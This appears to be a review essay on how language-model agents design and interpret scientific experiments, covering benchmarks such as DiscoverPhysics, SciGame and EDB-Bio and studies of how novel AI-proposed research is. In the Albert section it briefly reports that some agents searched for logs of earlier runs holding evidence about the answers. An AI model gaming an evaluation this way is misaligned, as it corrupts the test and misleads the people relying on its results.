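DiscoverPhysics has 22 simulated worlds. Some contain particles that the agent can't see, and others have a constant push in one direction or a force that changes with time. In the opening prompt, the agent gets instructions to find the laws and a warning that they may differ from ours, but no hint of how they differ.

In the world called "oscillator", a particle at the origin exerts a force on a second particle. The force starts as attraction, then turns into repulsion and back every four units of time. In each round, the agent chooses where the second particle starts, how fast it moves and when to measure it. The agent also sets one number for each particle, without knowing that the first particle's number is the strength of the force and the second's is its inertia. The simulator returns the measurements with about 5% noise. The agent can also write a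 candidate law as code and have a fitting program find the constants that best match the data so far.

After at most 16 rounds, the agent submits its law as a short written explanation and a Python program. It passes if the program predicts new trajectories with a squared error below 10% of their variance and Claude Opus 4.6 scores the explanation at least 9 out of 10 on the researchers' rubric. Without the explanation requirement, an agent could pass by fitting a flexible formula to the motion without identifying the law behind it.

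Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in the oscillator world. In the first run, velocities rose and fell in the early measurements, so the agent measured over much longer times. It then fitted a force that varies with time and submitted the right law after four rounds. In the second run, the agent guessed that the force was steady and fell off as 1/r. It then measured over shorter and shorter times and submitted the wrong law after five rounds.

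Those shorter measurements could hardly have revealed the mistake. Suppose the second particle starts at rest and stays at roughly the same distance from the first. A steady acceleration a moves it by at²/2 in time t, while an acceleration of a cos(πt/2) moves it by 4a(1 − cos(πt/2))/π².

| Time of measurement | Distance moved, steady force | Distance moved, oscillating force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.020a | 0.020a |
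| 1 | 0.50a | 0.41a |
| 2 | 2.00a | 0.81a |
| 4 | 8.00a | 0 |

At a time of 0.2, the two predictions differ by less than 1%, too little to detect through the noise. By a time of 4, the oscillating force has brought the particle back to its starting point. The agent made the same mistake as the physicists who set their polarisers only at 0 and 90 degrees, where quantum mechanics and the simple local model agree.

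### Chosen experiments against random ones

Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds in a single attempt, and 50% when one success in five attempts was enough. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. The five-attempt figures are generous, because a scientist with five conflicting answers to a real question would not know which to believe. Still, progress was fast, since GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, passed 1% in a single attempt.

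Wiemann and colleagues tested whether the agents' choices of experiment helped by replacing those choices with random starting conditions. Both leading models did better with their own experiments, while the open-source models did about equally well either way.

The two leading models also used their experiments differently. When both were limited to two, four or eight rounds, GPT-5.5 explained the worlds better than Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's predictions kept getting more accurate with more rounds, but its explanations barely improved after four. Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds, and by then they were better than GPT-5.5's. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants.

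However, random placement is a weak baseline. The study didn't compare the agents with a program that calculates which experiment would best separate the candidate laws, as Murphy's Model Discovery Agent does, so it can't show how much better the agents' choices could have been.

### Why the failed runs failed

Wiemann and colleagues write that failures came mainly from too little experimentation. Their own breakdown is more mixed. It covers 50 runs in the 11 public worlds whose predictions were not accurate enough, and assigns each a single main cause:

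| Main cause | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Experiments didn't separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Stopped experimenting too soon | 3 | 0 |
| Faulty code or numerical method | 7 | 8 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warnings from the fitting program | 2 | 2 |

Of the 50 failures, 12 came from poor or insufficient experiments and 15 from not considering the right kind of law. Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including those from its own runs, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

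In one run, in a world with a simple gravity-like force, Opus 4.7 concluded that the moving particle's inertia had no effect, even though none of its experiments had varied the inertia alone. This is the same basic confounding problem as in the fertiliser trial.

The first two causes in the table are hard to separate. In another world, the 30 background particles belong to three hidden species, one of which repels. In all ten runs, the two models submitted a law that treated the particles as identical. Both models measured the combined pull from far away, but neither released a probe close to a single particle, which would have measured that particle's strength directly. An agent that assumes the particles are identical has little reason to run that experiment, but the data contained hints that they differ. In two runs, Opus 4.7 worked out different strengths for different particles, then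 discarded the result as overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern). GPT-5.5 didn't try another kind of law even after four fits in a row stalled at a large error.

Agents sometimes design experiments well even when the data are noisy. In a world with a constant sideways drift, Opus 4.7 often explained the physics correctly with 50% noise. In one run, it saw that two identical experiments gave very different results, so it decided to run long experiments and average over many repetitions.

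### Albert's five worlds

ARIA, a British research funder, built a test with a wider range of subjects. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a group of language-model agents with separate jobs. After an initial exploration, one agent proposes several hypotheses with an experiment for each, another picks which hypothesis to test, and a third runs the experiment. Albert has up to 24 hours in each of five virtual worlds. Each world has about five hidden rules and three to six instruments.

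With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one of the relationships in a world of causes and effects. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and there were some that no model found. Rowstron and Chadha keep the rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't judge why the missed rules were hard to find.

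The scoring was lenient because it used the best of three runs and didn't penalise false rules, so an agent could add speculative rules without lowering its score. In early trials, some agents looked for the logs of previous runs, which contained useful evidence about the answers. Rowstron and Chadha then isolated the runs from one another.

In a second task, Albert had to find the best alloy. The recipe has 40 adjustable quantities, and each experiment returns noisy readings of properties such as hardness and conductivity. The final score is based on the alloy's true quality rather than the noisy readings, and each experiment after the first 15 lowers it.

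The noise makes it risky to submit the alloy with the best reading without retesting it. If 20 alloys were equally good and each reading had a standard error of 2 points, the highest reading would on average be almost 4 points too high. An agent should therefore use some of its experiments to retest the most promising alloy, even though each retest means testing one fewer new alloy.

Rowstron and Chadha ran Albert 50 times in each of several configurations. Letting it write its own analysis code, or remember strategies from earlier runs, helped surprisingly little. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. Many of the Gemini models' programs were also too large to finish in the time allowed.

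For comparison, Rowstron and Chadha built an ordinary optimiser with the help of a coding tool. They plot its scores next to Albert's but don't state in words which did better or by how much. The optimiser had an advantage because its makers already understood the problem when they wrote the code.

### When preset experiments work better

Instead of choosing its own experiments, an agent can be given random ones or measurements from a preset design. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared preset and self-chosen experiments using the same laws and the same models, including GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the DiscoverPhysics study. SciGame has 20 classical laws and 24 relations from papers that appeared between April and September 2026, plus an altered version of each law and relation.

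In the easier half of SciGame, the agent sees both versions of the law and has to say which one holds. It gets a formula,

prediction = (1 − s) × original law + s × altered law,

where s is 0 or 1. Any experiment for which the two laws predict different values settles the question, since the agent can solve the formula for s. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in more than 95% of runs on the recent relations after one experiment.

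In the harder half, the agent has to find the law without being given any candidates. For altered versions of the recent relations, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in 9.7% of runs from four preset measurements, and in 16.7% when it chose its own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. GPT-6 Astra's gain may come partly from running more experiments, because agents that chose their own could run more than four.

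Zhao and colleagues also compared preset measurements with ones the agent chose itself, at eight experiments and under a looser standard that requires accurate predictions but not the exact formula. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 65.3% of runs with preset measurements and 30.6% of runs with its own. The comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage of choosing, because an agent that chose its own experiments seems to have counted as successful only if it had submitted its answer by the eighth, while an agent with preset measurements always answered after receiving them.

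Even so, SciGame suggests that preset measurements are a sensible default when only a few experiments are possible. An agent that starts with no data has little basis for its first few choices, and when agents chose their own experiments, their success rates rose mainly after the fourth experiment. Preset measurements can cover the range of inputs from the start.

SciGame also confirms that choosing among known hypotheses is much easier than finding an unknown law. When GPT-6 Astra failed in the harder half, the most common reason was that it had not recovered the exact equation. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit a polynomial instead of looking for a physically motivated formula.

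### Real biological results

Testing models on invented laws stops them from recalling the answer, but it also removes the background knowledge that a scientist would use to judge which experiment is relevant. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this judgement with published data. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 hypotheses about how drugs affect genes, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits.

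A typical hypothesis is that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The experiment that tested this directly is hidden from the language model. The model sees up to 16 related results, such as the effect of the same drug on other cells or of a similar drug on the same cells. After each result, it states the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Given one of each, they would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time. But their probabilities were poorly calibrated, and hypotheses turned out true more often than the models predicted. On a standard measure of forecasting error, neither model did significantly better than always answering 50%.

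All the models also overreacted to evidence. Igoe and colleagues measured this by comparing how far a result moved a model's stated log odds with how far it should have moved them, judging by how often the hypotheses turned out true. They summarised the comparison as a slope, where 1 means the updates are the right size and a lower value means they are too large.

Qwen3, an open model, overreacted to results when it answered without reasoning first. Its slope was 0.13. Suppose a result moves it from 50% to 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. The right odds would be 10 to the power of 0.13, or about 1.35 to 1, which is a probability of 57%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less than Qwen3.

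Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 with a scoring rule that gives the best average score for honest probabilities. One version of the resulting model, Ibis0, had a slope of 0.89, close to the ideal.

### Choosing among 16 candidates

In a separate test, the 16 related experiments are a menu. The model knows what each experiment is but not its result, and it picks one at a time to reveal. Igoe and colleagues measured how much the first choice reduced the uncertainty about the hypothesis, which can't exceed 1 bit:

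| How the first experiment was chosen | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| Calculated, using imagined results | 0.155 |
| Calculated, using past results from similar experiments | 0.131 |
| Best result from asking a language model directly | 0.062 |
| At random | 0.023 |

For the calculated choice in the first row, a separate model writes two hypothetical results for each candidate, one positive and one negative. Ibis0 estimates how likely each kind of result is and how probable the main hypothesis would be after each one. The program then picks the candidate with the highest expected information gain. This takes five model calls per candidate, or 80 for the full menu.

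Calibration matters here because a model that overreacts to evidence will overestimate how informative an experiment is. Suppose the current probability is 50%, and a barely relevant experiment should move it to only 60% or 40%, which provides 0.03 bits of information. A model that would jump to 95% or 5% would estimate 0.71 bits, more than the 0.28 bits from a much better experiment that should move the probability to 80% or 20%.

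Yet when Igoe and colleagues asked Ibis0 directly to pick an experiment, it did no better than the models without its training, probably because that training taught it to judge results it had already seen. Ibis0 could supply the probabilities needed to calculate Lindley's measure, but apparently didn't do the rest of the calculation on its own.

The advantage of 0.155 over 0.062 bits may be somewhat inflated, because a version of Ibis0 also measured the information gained. The calculation was therefore choosing experiments that would move the beliefs of a closely related model. The calculated choice was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 on a different measure, the probability given to the correct answer as experiments accumulated. For the drug data, the best calculated and directly prompted choices were statistically tied.

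### What agents do with the results

A well-chosen experiment is of little use if the agent ignores its result. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for cases of agents ignoring results in more than 25,000 runs across eight kinds of task. In one task, an agent has to identify the metal ions in a limited amount of solution, using steps such as adding reagents and heating it. Other tasks mainly involve following a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation.

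A language model labelled each step in a sample of the runs, using labels such as hypothesis, test, evidence and change of belief. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the sample contained 619 runs. In 68% of them, the agent gathered at least one piece of evidence and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In 26%, it revised a belief after a result contradicted that belief.

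The last figure is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's beliefs. If contradictions arose in half the runs, for example, the agents would have responded to about half of them. The 68% includes procedural tasks, but agents still ignored evidence in 60% of runs on tasks that required testing hypotheses.

The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which all have stronger successors. But similar failures occurred with DiscoverPhysics. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a law although it was 3.7 standard deviations from the agent's own data, a mismatch that would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 tries.

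Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model can't fix these failures. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5%. But they tested only two simple kinds of software, which differ mainly in how the model calls its tools.

More elaborate software has since improved results substantially. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 maintain several rival causal models of a DiscoverPhysics world. Before each experiment, GPT-5.5 looks for the experiment on which the models' predictions differ most and records those predictions. It then revises the models that were wrong and rejects any revision that contradicts earlier data. The share of worlds passed in a single attempt rose from 7% to 56%. The 7% is well below the 22% that Wiemann and colleagues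 found for GPT-5.5 on the full set of worlds, so figures from different studies aren't directly comparable.

EvoSCM changes both how the agent chooses experiments and how it interprets them, so the overall improvement doesn't show which change matters more. A hint comes from Yu and colleagues' system, EpiCompass, which records every hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. On NewtonBench with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it cut the share of runs in which the agent stuck to a belief despite recognising contrary evidence from 15.7% to 9.5%. The share in which the agent explored too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. Better records seem to help agents learn from the experiments they run more than they help them think of different ones.

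EpiCompass also reports more recent DiscoverPhysics scores. Gemini 3.7 Flash with EpiCompass passed 15% of the worlds in one attempt and 36% in three, compared with 6% and 18% for a simple agent.

### Instruments, costs and questions nobody asked

In most of these tests, the agent can only choose settings or pick from a list. A DiscoverPhysics agent can't build a new detector, for example. Its simulated measurements have random noise but no systematic errors, such as those caused by a badly calibrated instrument. EDB-Bio and the alloy task treat all experiments as requiring the same resources, whereas a real laboratory might have to choose between a test that takes an afternoon and one that takes a year.

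Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave agents more freedom. In LongChang, their virtual room, an agent can push, throw and hold balls and boxes, and build devices from parts such as rods, springs and hinges. One physical law is different in 14 of the 15 scenes, but nobody tells the agent this or asks it to find anything, so it has to notice something odd and decide to investigate.

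GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs. Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 5, never did both. Opus 5 named the right law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check for whether its experiments justified all its claims.

In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. Repeating the collision between a red and a blue ball can't distinguish the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra instead made two red balls collide. Swapping would leave both red, while flipping would turn both blue. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

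In another scene, an invisible force pushes the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for a while. Both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the red ball start moving again by itself. GPT-6 Astra postponed the collision test it had planned, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its original plan.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue for each scene, its success rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. This suggests that some of its failures came from not investigating the right question, but it still failed in most runs with this help.

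Being able to build instruments may have helped too. Without them, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell to 4.8%, but that is a drop from only about seven successes to two in 42 runs. Its devices were simple: to compare the weights of two balls, it built a flat weighing pan, then added walls when a ball drifted off. This is arranging known parts in a new way, but here the agent also had to decide for itself what it needed to measure. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because GPT-6 Astra stopped after about 40 either way, sometimes with questions still open.

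## Do language models propose new experiments or familiar ones?

Outside simulated worlds, researchers have no answer key, so they can judge whether a language model's proposals are new only by comparing them with what people have already published or would have thought of anyway.

Physicists disagree about what such comparisons will show. In *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, Chua (2026) reported for Physics World on a session at the American Physical Society's March 2026 summit. Matthew Ginsberg, who works at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, said language models "generate the consensus response to hard questions", while the best physicists depart from the consensus. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard predicted the models would surpass human intelligence within five years. The speakers broadly agreed that people still contribute taste, a sense of which questions are good, but Ginsberg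 and Schwartz both thought AI might acquire it within a decade.

### Reasons to expect familiar proposals

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the problem comes from how developers train language models. Their running example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that carry ions through a battery without liquid. Several laboratories may have tried a family of materials and dropped it without publishing. Chemists also learn which published recipes need adjustments that nobody wrote down. A model trained on papers gets neither kind of knowledge.

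There is good evidence that failed attempts are informative. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses picked conditions for making new vanadium selenites better than experienced chemists did. But a model without data on failures won't necessarily favour familiar experiments. It might instead propose one that looks new because everyone who tried it failed and didn't publish the result.

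Their second argument is that training on human preferences can steer models toward familiar ideas. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on which answers people prefer. Raters tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, and earlier research found that this training narrows the range of a model's output. A model asked for a better electrolyte may therefore return to two well-studied families, LLZO and NASICON. Bisht and colleagues argue that adding a critic agent doesn't solve this, because the critic can only choose among proposals the model has already produced. The critic may even make the problem worse. Djajadikerta points out that automated reviewers tend to reward consistency with existing science, so a radically new way of framing a problem would probably score badly.

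### The hypothesis hivemind

To test for this narrowing, Bisht and colleagues ran their "hypothesis hivemind" experiment on 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They used 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and inferred the hypothesis they tested. This task has a right answer, so the responses should be similar. In the other, the model read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis extending it, which should allow much more variety. Each model did each task ten times per paper, giving 24,480 hypotheses.

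A separate program converted every hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Bisht and colleagues then calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. For the new hypotheses, the averages were:

| Hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
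| Models from different companies, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Switching to another company's model therefore adds little variety. Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contains. Ten identical hypotheses would count as 1, and ten unrelated ones as 10. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9, and one from each of ten models counted as 3.6. Even ten hypotheses about ten different papers reached only 6.5. They calculated this estimate from the same similarities, so it isn't independent evidence.

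The experiment shows that the models converge, but not why. It didn't test versions of the models from before preference training, so it can't show that this training is the cause. It also didn't include human participants, and ten biologists who read the same paper might agree just as much. The prompt may have contributed too, because it asked for a hypothesis based on a gap or open question in the paper. If a paper mentions two open questions, most answers will probably be about one or the other. Each request was also separate, so a model couldn't see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them.

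### Do similar hypotheses lead to similar experiments?

Differences between hypotheses do not necessarily match differences between the experiments that test them. Physicists tested the hypothesis that weak interactions violate parity with cobalt nuclei and with muons, using very different equipment. Meselson and Stahl tested three rival hypotheses about DNA with one experiment. Similarity scores can also miss the most important difference between two hypotheses. "Faster cooling raises conductivity" and "faster cooling lowers conductivity" would probably get a high similarity score because they share almost all their words, but they predict opposite results.

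In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) examined the experiments that language models propose. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments alone and another five as a team of several copies. One run failed, which left 415 experiments. Other agents then carried out nearly all of them.

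To find out which proposals were obvious, Kanke asked the same six models to list ten natural follow-ups to each paper. Of the 415 proposed experiments, 44% matched something on these lists. A panel of three AI reviewers judged that only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, on a faster way of generating text, the four larger models all put the same experiment first, a check of a correctness argument in the paper's appendix, whether they worked alone or as a team. In this case, the models converged on experiments as well as on hypotheses.

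But the models differed greatly. The reviewers judged that 42 of GPT-6 Astra's 70 experiments went beyond the paper in a way that wasn't obvious, and GPT-6.1 Sol did equally well. Only 7 of Claude Fable 5.1's 70 experiments did so. All these models learned largely from published text, so this training can't by itself explain why some propose obvious experiments so much more often. The less obvious experiments were at least as likely as the others to be sound, valuable and new.

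These judgements need some caution because the reviewers were language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol itself. However, all three separately put the same two models ahead. A bigger limitation is that no human researchers proposed experiments from the same papers, so the study can't show whether 44% is high.

### Ideas from a language model and from experts

The best-known comparison with people is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, September 2024), in which 49 researchers in language processing each wrote one idea. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. Another language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing who had written them.

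The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison somewhat favored the AI. Its ideas were the top-ranked ones from a pool of 4,000 per topic, while 37 of the 49 researchers thought of theirs during the ten days the study gave them. On average, the researchers ranked their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was typical of their work rather than their best.

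For a follow-up published in June 2025, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 of them human and 24 from the AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results blind. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after:

| Score | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
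|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures, erasing the AI's early advantage. The AI ideas ended up lower on every measure, but with only 43 ideas those final differences could be due to chance, so the results don't show that the human ideas were better.

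The drop seems to have happened mainly because reviewers could now see whether the method worked and whether the experiments had suitable comparisons, which they had rarely considered when reading the proposals. Unrealistic experiments also contributed. Six of the AI proposals called for people to judge the results, and the researchers replaced these judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one case, the plan to use native speakers of several languages had been a major reason for the reviewers' initial excitement. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

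The follow-up is limited as evidence about experiment design because the researchers could change the datasets, measurements and comparisons, though not the proposed method. They made about three changes per project, so the final scores reflect the AI's ideas for methods more than its experiments.

### Newer comparisons

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison using 2026 models and having experts carry out the ideas. The nearest equivalent is a blind review in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 reviewers scored 96 AI proposals and 96 research papers from 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was much larger for expected success, where the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71.

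One of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, outscored the papers for soundness and contribution. However, this is a weaker test than the 2024 study. It compared untested proposals with papers reporting completed work. The reviewers also labelled the proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, so the review was not effectively blind. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and none was a flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic.

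In a larger experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave language models the literature up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how often these matched what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the human papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. The proposals shared problems and motivations with the human papers far more often than they shared methods or research plans.

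So the models do more than predict what the field will do next. A proposal that matches no human paper might be an opportunity that people have overlooked, but the reviewers thought these proposals were the least likely to succeed. They gave them an average score of 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for AI proposals that matched a human paper.

An experiment can be useful without being new, and the main measure in Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark is results rather than novelty. By that measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, based on the computing time needed to reach the same score. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

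### AI-Mandel: from the literature to a blueprint

In physics, a system called AI-Mandel reads papers and then designs a specific apparatus. Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025), in *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents*, built it around PyTheus, the program that searches for optical layouts. A person normally has to tell PyTheus what the apparatus should achieve, but AI-Mandel chooses that goal itself.

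It starts with a researcher agent, which receives three random quantum physics abstracts, instructions for using PyTheus, and two concepts that nobody has yet combined. A separate program, trained to predict which combinations will have a high impact, supplies the two concepts. The agent can search the literature before it writes three ideas and picks one.

A second agent checks whether the idea is too similar to earlier ones, and a third checks whether PyTheus could handle it. Either can send it back with comments. Once both accept it, another agent translates the idea into an input file for PyTheus and corrects the file if PyTheus returns an error. If the search succeeds, physicists receive the idea with a layout of light sources and detectors.

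AI-Mandel generated 187 accepted ideas, and PyTheus found layouts for 184 of them. These layouts achieve their goals in simulation, but that doesn't mean they are worth building. Arlt and colleagues picked seven (about 4%) as the most promising for a full research project and developed two of them into papers. They believe many of the others could also become papers, but they were judging their own system.

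One of the two papers began with AI-Mandel's proposal for exchanging the quantum states of two distant photons without the entanglement that the two sites usually have to share first. The physicists analysing the layout noticed that part of it was a new form of quantum teleportation, which transfers a quantum state without sending the particle itself. AI-Mandel had not identified this. As with Melvin's puzzling result, people found the more general idea in the machine's design. AI-Mandel still arranges known parts in new ways, but choosing what to build is a step beyond the earlier programs.

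### Why novelty is hard to measure

Each of these studies needs a way to judge novelty, and no method is very reliable. Expert ratings are the usual standard. But when Si and colleagues split the reviewers of the ideas in their 2024 study into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked at the top and bottom, the groups agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

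Experts also find more overlap with earlier research when they look for it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for copying in 50 AI-written proposals and papers. In 24% of them, the experts found a method copied or largely borrowed without credit, and the original researchers confirmed it. These included two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. The study included no human proposals, so it can't show whether people borrow less.

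Automatic literature searches miss many of these cases. Proposals that the experts rated as direct copies had already passed such a check, which typically rejected only about 1% of proposals. An old method described in new words is easy to miss. A search also can't find failed attempts that nobody published, so it may label a known dead end as new.

Similarity scores are easy to compute and consistent, but researchers have to choose the score above which two ideas count as duplicates. Si and colleagues set it at 0.8. The average pair of hypotheses from a single model in the hivemind experiment fell below that cutoff, but the two studies used different programs to represent meaning, so their scores aren't comparable. A low score also doesn't indicate quality, since nonsense can be very unlike everything in the literature.

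Many systems use a language model to judge novelty, which is an especially fragile method. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) asked six models which of two ideas was more novel. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without saying which, could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Showing the judges related papers helped little. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 ideas that experts had rated. The models avoided both ends of the scale, even though the reasons they gave resembled the experts'. An AI scientist that filters its own ideas with such a judge could easily discard the most original ones.

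### Can sampling and search overcome the pull of consensus?

A model's typical answer may be familiar, but the model can produce thousands, and a rare good one may be enough. However, many of those answers may repeat each other. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were not near-duplicates, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them.

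Changing the model's input works better. Zhong and colleagues scored how varied sets of proposals were, and human papers on machine-learning systems scored 85 out of 100. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 33 when the model received only a description of the field, and 83 when it received an assigned topic and access to earlier proposals. This comparison somewhat favors the model because the human set was much larger, which gave each paper more chances to resemble another. AI-Mandel's ideas were also more varied when it received its earlier ideas and pairs of concepts to combine. Bisht and colleagues accept that language models can connect distant fields, but doubt that they can produce ideas that contradict their training data.

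But more variety did not make the proposals much closer to what researchers did next. To benefit from variety, a system also needs to recognise which ideas are good, and running them is more reliable than asking a judge. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had models write and run 50 ideas each for improving language model training, and the best of the 50 beat the standard solution. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) notes that in this line of work, search guided by such results did well, but using them for reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) could make the ideas less diverse.

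### What the results in mathematics show

The strongest evidence that language models can do more than repeat what they have read comes from mathematics in 2026. That year, AI systems solved several well-known open problems, whose solutions they could not have copied from the published literature.

People had already posed these problems, so the results don't show that AI systems can choose good questions. They also don't show how often the systems are right on the first attempt, which matters much less in mathematics than in experimental science. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof checker can accept a proof or locate an error within seconds, while an attempt to make a new material can take months. They don't dispute that AI can make discoveries on its own in mathematics.

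Suppose one proposal in 200 is correct and a system has to test them one at a time. It will need 200 tests on average. These would take about half an hour with a proof checker that needs ten seconds per test, more than five months of continuous running with a 20-hour centrifuge run like Meselson and Stahl's, and a century with a half-year experiment like Wu's. The same success rate can therefore be excellent in one field and useless in another. Quantum optics is closer to mathematics in this respect, because PyTheus can test a layout in simulation before anyone builds it.

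An experiment's result is also harder to interpret than a proof checker's. When chemists measure how well a new electrolyte conducts, the reading depends on the material itself, the boundaries between its crystal grains, and the contacts with the electrodes. A low reading could mean the idea was wrong or the sample was badly made, and finding out which may take another experiment.

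## What has happened when AI-proposed experiments were run in real laboratories?

Since 2025, several research groups have run AI-proposed experiments on cells, microbes and materials. People did part of the work in every project, though some announcements credit the AI with nearly the whole discovery. How much the AI contributed depends on who chose the problem, proposed the hypothesis, and designed the measurement and its controls, and on who or what carried it out. It also depends on what the experiment found and how new that was.

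### Robin and macular degeneration

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two of the best-known systems. One is Robin, built by FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) had already described in *Robin* how they used the system to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Robin is a workflow that uses three language-model agents, two to search the literature and one, called Finch, to analyse data. The researchers chose the disease and gave Robin only its name. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten possible mechanisms of the disease, each with a laboratory test for drugs that might act on it. A language model then compared the ten proposals in pairs, and the one it ranked first was to increase phagocytosis (the swallowing of debris by cells) in a layer of cells behind the retina.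 These cells clear away worn-out pieces of the eye's light-sensing cells, but do so less well in people with the disease.

Robin then reviewed about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. The language model judged 300 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random, and a statistical formula turned the results into a ranking. When the model saw the same pair again, it chose the same drug 88% of the time, compared with 61% for experts. The researchers had based its instructions on experts' choices, and on average 7.25 of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, but this agreement doesn't show that the model can pick drugs that work.

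The researchers tested the top five candidates on a standard line of human retinal cells. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescently labeled pieces of light-sensing cells. The researchers instead used particles made from *E. coli* bacteria, because these were available. The particles glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed, so brighter cells have swallowed more. Control cells received only the solvent. Using bacterial particles made the test easier to run but less like the disease, since cells may take up bacteria and worn-out pieces of light-sensing cells in different ways.

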